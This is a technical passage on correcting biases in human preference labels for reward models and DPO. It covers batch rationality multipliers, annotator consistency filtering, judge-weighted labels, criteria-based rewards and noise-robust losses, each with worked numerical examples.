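The rating correction doesn't transfer directly to preference labels. It converts scores into ranks, and a choice between two responses has no score to convert. It also needs a single ranking of all items, but the responses in successive pairs usually answer different prompts. And it removes shifts in the standard for a high score, which mostly cancel out when an annotator compares two responses. For pairs, the developer can instead fit the carry-over terms for the previous choice and the previous responses, then drop them after training, as with the order term. The rating correction can still be used on any separate ratings in the data, although it doesn't account for the tendency Huang and colleagues found to repeat the previous rating.

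### Putting batches on one scale

If the data show which batch each label came from, the developer can give each batch its own multiplier k:

log-odds of choosing the first response = k × (r₁ − r₂) + g

The correction for similar models in the Chatbot Arena votes uses the same method. Suppose annotators judged the same pairs in two batches and chose the better response 73% of the time in the wide batch and 88% in the narrow one. These rates correspond to score gaps of about 1 and 2 in log-odds. Setting k to 1 for the wide batch and 2 for the narrow one lets a single set of scores fit both.

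This works only if the batches share pairs, or at least if the developer assigned pairs to batches at random. Otherwise, larger quality differences in the second batch look the same as a range effect. A multiplier also can't correct a changed trade-off between accuracy and style. To correct that, the developer has to give each batch its own weights on the two qualities, as in the range test, and decide which batch's weights the model should learn.

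### Using repeats to judge consistency

Repeated items show whether a person gives the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues use this to sort responses into four types:

| Type | Signal about the person's values | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: an answer without an opinion behind it | None | Exclude or give little weight |
| Constructed preference: a view formed on the spot | Weak | Improve the question, interpret with caution |
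| Measurement artifact: a misread task or scale | None | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Strong, though it may be unsettled | Use for training |

They propose four consistency tests. A person should give similar answers at different times, under different wordings and in different presentation orders, and should take similar positions on different items that involve the same value.

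Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence comes from ratings, not pairwise choices. In PRISM, one person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. They based these judgments on their reading of the content, because the ratings alone can't show why someone changed an answer.

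They then turned to PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. There they measured each person's inconsistency by comparing how much their ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much random selections of their ratings varied. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

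The 18.6% figure may combine two counts. The paper's appendix describes repeated samples of five annotators, in which the majority label changed for 17 prompts when only consistent annotators were sampled and for 11 when only inconsistent ones were. Together these 28 prompts would be 18.6% of about 150. If the figure is that sum, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority label for only about 11% of prompts.

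The measure may also favour strict judges. Someone who rates everything in a theme near 100 has little room to vary and counts as consistent, while someone who distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones can count as inconsistent. So the result shows that filtering can change the majority label, but not that the new label is better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

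Filtering may remove people with real but unsettled views. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that strict filtering can discard valid signal, so they propose excluding responses that fail every test and giving partly consistent ones a lower weight. This weighting protects some unsettled views but still gives them less influence. In the harm ratings, it would also have shifted influence from lenient annotators to strict ones. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that a general model of noise can't replace the four types, because an answer with no opinion behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording.

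Filtering preference labels by how consistently annotators judge repeated pairs has further pitfalls. An annotator with no preference between two responses will repeat the first choice only half the time, while one who chooses the better response with log-odds of 2 will repeat it 79% of the time. A filter that ignores difficulty therefore penalises annotators who were given the closest pairs. Small samples also make the measured rate unreliable. With 16 repeats, an annotator who truly switches 20% of the time could easily appear to switch anywhere from 0% to 40% of the time. And an annotator who always clicks left is perfectly consistent if the responses keep the same positions, so the worst annotators pass the filter unless the developer swaps the positions in the repeats.

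### Weighting each label by its likely rationality

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* takes the batch multiplier down to single labels. Economists and machine-learning researchers call this multiplier the rationality parameter, because a high value means that people nearly always choose the option with the higher reward. The usual symbol is β, but b avoids confusion with the constant in DPO:

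P(chosen over rejected) = σ( b × (r(chosen) − r(rejected)) ), where b = σ( k(θ − D) )

D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. As D rises, b falls, reaching one half when D equals the threshold θ, and here k sets how sharply it falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a label with D = 0.2 has a b of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 has a b of 0.05.

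Suppose three-quarters of the labels favour a biased answer and get a b of 0.05, while the rest favour the correct answer and get 0.95. Equal weights give a fitted gap of 1.1 in favour of the biased answer, whereas these weights give a gap of about 2.5 in favour of the correct one.

This works only if the weights differ between labels. If every label gets the same b, the best-fitting score gap is the log-odds of the labels divided by b, so lowering b only multiplies every gap by the same factor.

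The experiments used simulated annotators, who preferred a biased answer over the correct one in a set proportion of labels. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and tuned Mistral 7B with it. Before tuning, Mistral gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers, fixed b of 1 | Correct answers, b set label by label |
|---|---|---|
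| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Random weights and other fixed weights did about as badly as b = 1 when there were three biased labels for each correct one. On a second, much smaller data set, the method beat the fixed weights but did not convincingly beat the untuned model.

Success depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified with over 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with the fixed weight. It was at most one point higher for the four kinds where the judge's accuracy was below 55%. The researchers used 20 annotated examples of each kind to reverse the judge's scores where it was systematically wrong, and chose k and θ using known correct answers, which a developer correcting labels about tone or tact does not have. No baseline trained directly on the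 judge's verdicts, so it is unclear how much the simulated human labels contributed.

The method has a more basic problem with order effects, because the judge reads the prompt, the responses and the choice, none of which reveals the slot. Even if the judge knew the slot, the method couldn't correct for order in an even pair. The gap is zero, so b times the gap is also zero, and the model predicts 50% for any b, while the rate in the labels is 55%. Explaining that rate requires a term added to the gap, like g, rather than one that multiplies it.

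Another approach needs no context records. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) restrict what the reward model can learn by making the reward a weighted sum of AI-scored criteria, such as accuracy or overstated certainty. They added gender bias to preference labels for job recommendations. Policies trained with ordinary reward models became more stereotyped as the bias grew, while policies trained with the criteria-based rewards changed little. None of the criteria could express which gender a recommendation favoured.

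A slot artifact attached to an unlisted feature might be blocked in the same way, unless the feature is correlated with a listed one. A range effect would not be blocked, because it changes the weights on accuracy and style. But the developer could see those weights and adjust them, as Gaebler and colleagues did to reduce sycophancy.

### Noise-robust losses

Noise-robust versions of DPO don't try to identify the bad labels. They assume errors of a known form, usually that every label had the same probability ε of being flipped. If L is the ordinary DPO loss, one such version uses

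loss = [ (1 − ε) × L(chosen over rejected) − ε × L(rejected over chosen) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on the correct labels. If people truly prefer A 73% of the time and 10% of labels are flipped, the observed share is 68.4%, and the corrected loss recovers the 73%. A milder version adds the reversed loss with weight ε instead of subtracting it. It doesn't recover the original gap, but it stops unanimous labels from pushing the gap towards infinity. At ε = 0.1, the largest possible gap is 2.2.

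The assumption fits some errors in this field. If one annotator in ten always clicks the first slot and the slots are random, this is equivalent to flipping 5% of the labels at random, and the loss with ε = 0.05 corrects it exactly.

The correction for random flips fails when an artifact favours one kind of response. Random flips leave an even pair at 50%, whatever their rate, so they can't explain the new model's 53% win rate in the first example. If the developer assumes that ε is 0.1 and applies the correction, the 53% becomes 54% and the false lead grows from 0.12 to 0.15. At β = 0.1, the factor on the policy's odds rises from 3.3 to 4.5. Label-by-label weights can handle errors that all favour one kind of response, provided the judge can recognise them from the text. The order term is the right tool for a slot artifact, and it requires only knowing which slot each response was in.

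### What no correction can recover

If the new model's response always came second, the labels determine only the sum of the quality gap and the order effect. A lead of 0.2 could come entirely from quality, entirely from order, or from a quality gap of 0.5 and an order effect of −0.3. More labels of the same kind will make the estimate of the sum more precise but won't separate the two effects.

If a pair was judged in only one order, the developer can estimate the order effect from other pairs that the same annotators judged in both orders and subtract it, assuming that it was the same. Without such pairs, the developer can bound the true lead by assuming a plausible range for the order effect. If the measured lead is 0.2 and the order effect was between 0 and 0.3, the true lead is between −0.1 and 0.2. The best remedy is to collect a few labels in the missing order. Adding 1,000 to an existing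 10,000 is enough to estimate the gap for an evenly matched pair to within about 0.07, if the annotators and their working conditions haven't changed.

A developer cannot recover a range effect from the final pairs alone if nobody stored the composition of the batches. The labels reflect trade-offs that annotators made between accuracy and style within ranges that the final pairs don't show. Timestamps and annotator identities may allow a developer to reconstruct what each person saw, but only if someone kept the pairs that were filtered out as ties or low-quality responses. Those pairs often set the ends of the range.

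Without such records, the developer can relabel a random sample of the old pairs in a batch of known composition. The shift in the odds shows how much the old labels differ from labels collected under the new conditions, although it also includes any change in the annotators since then.
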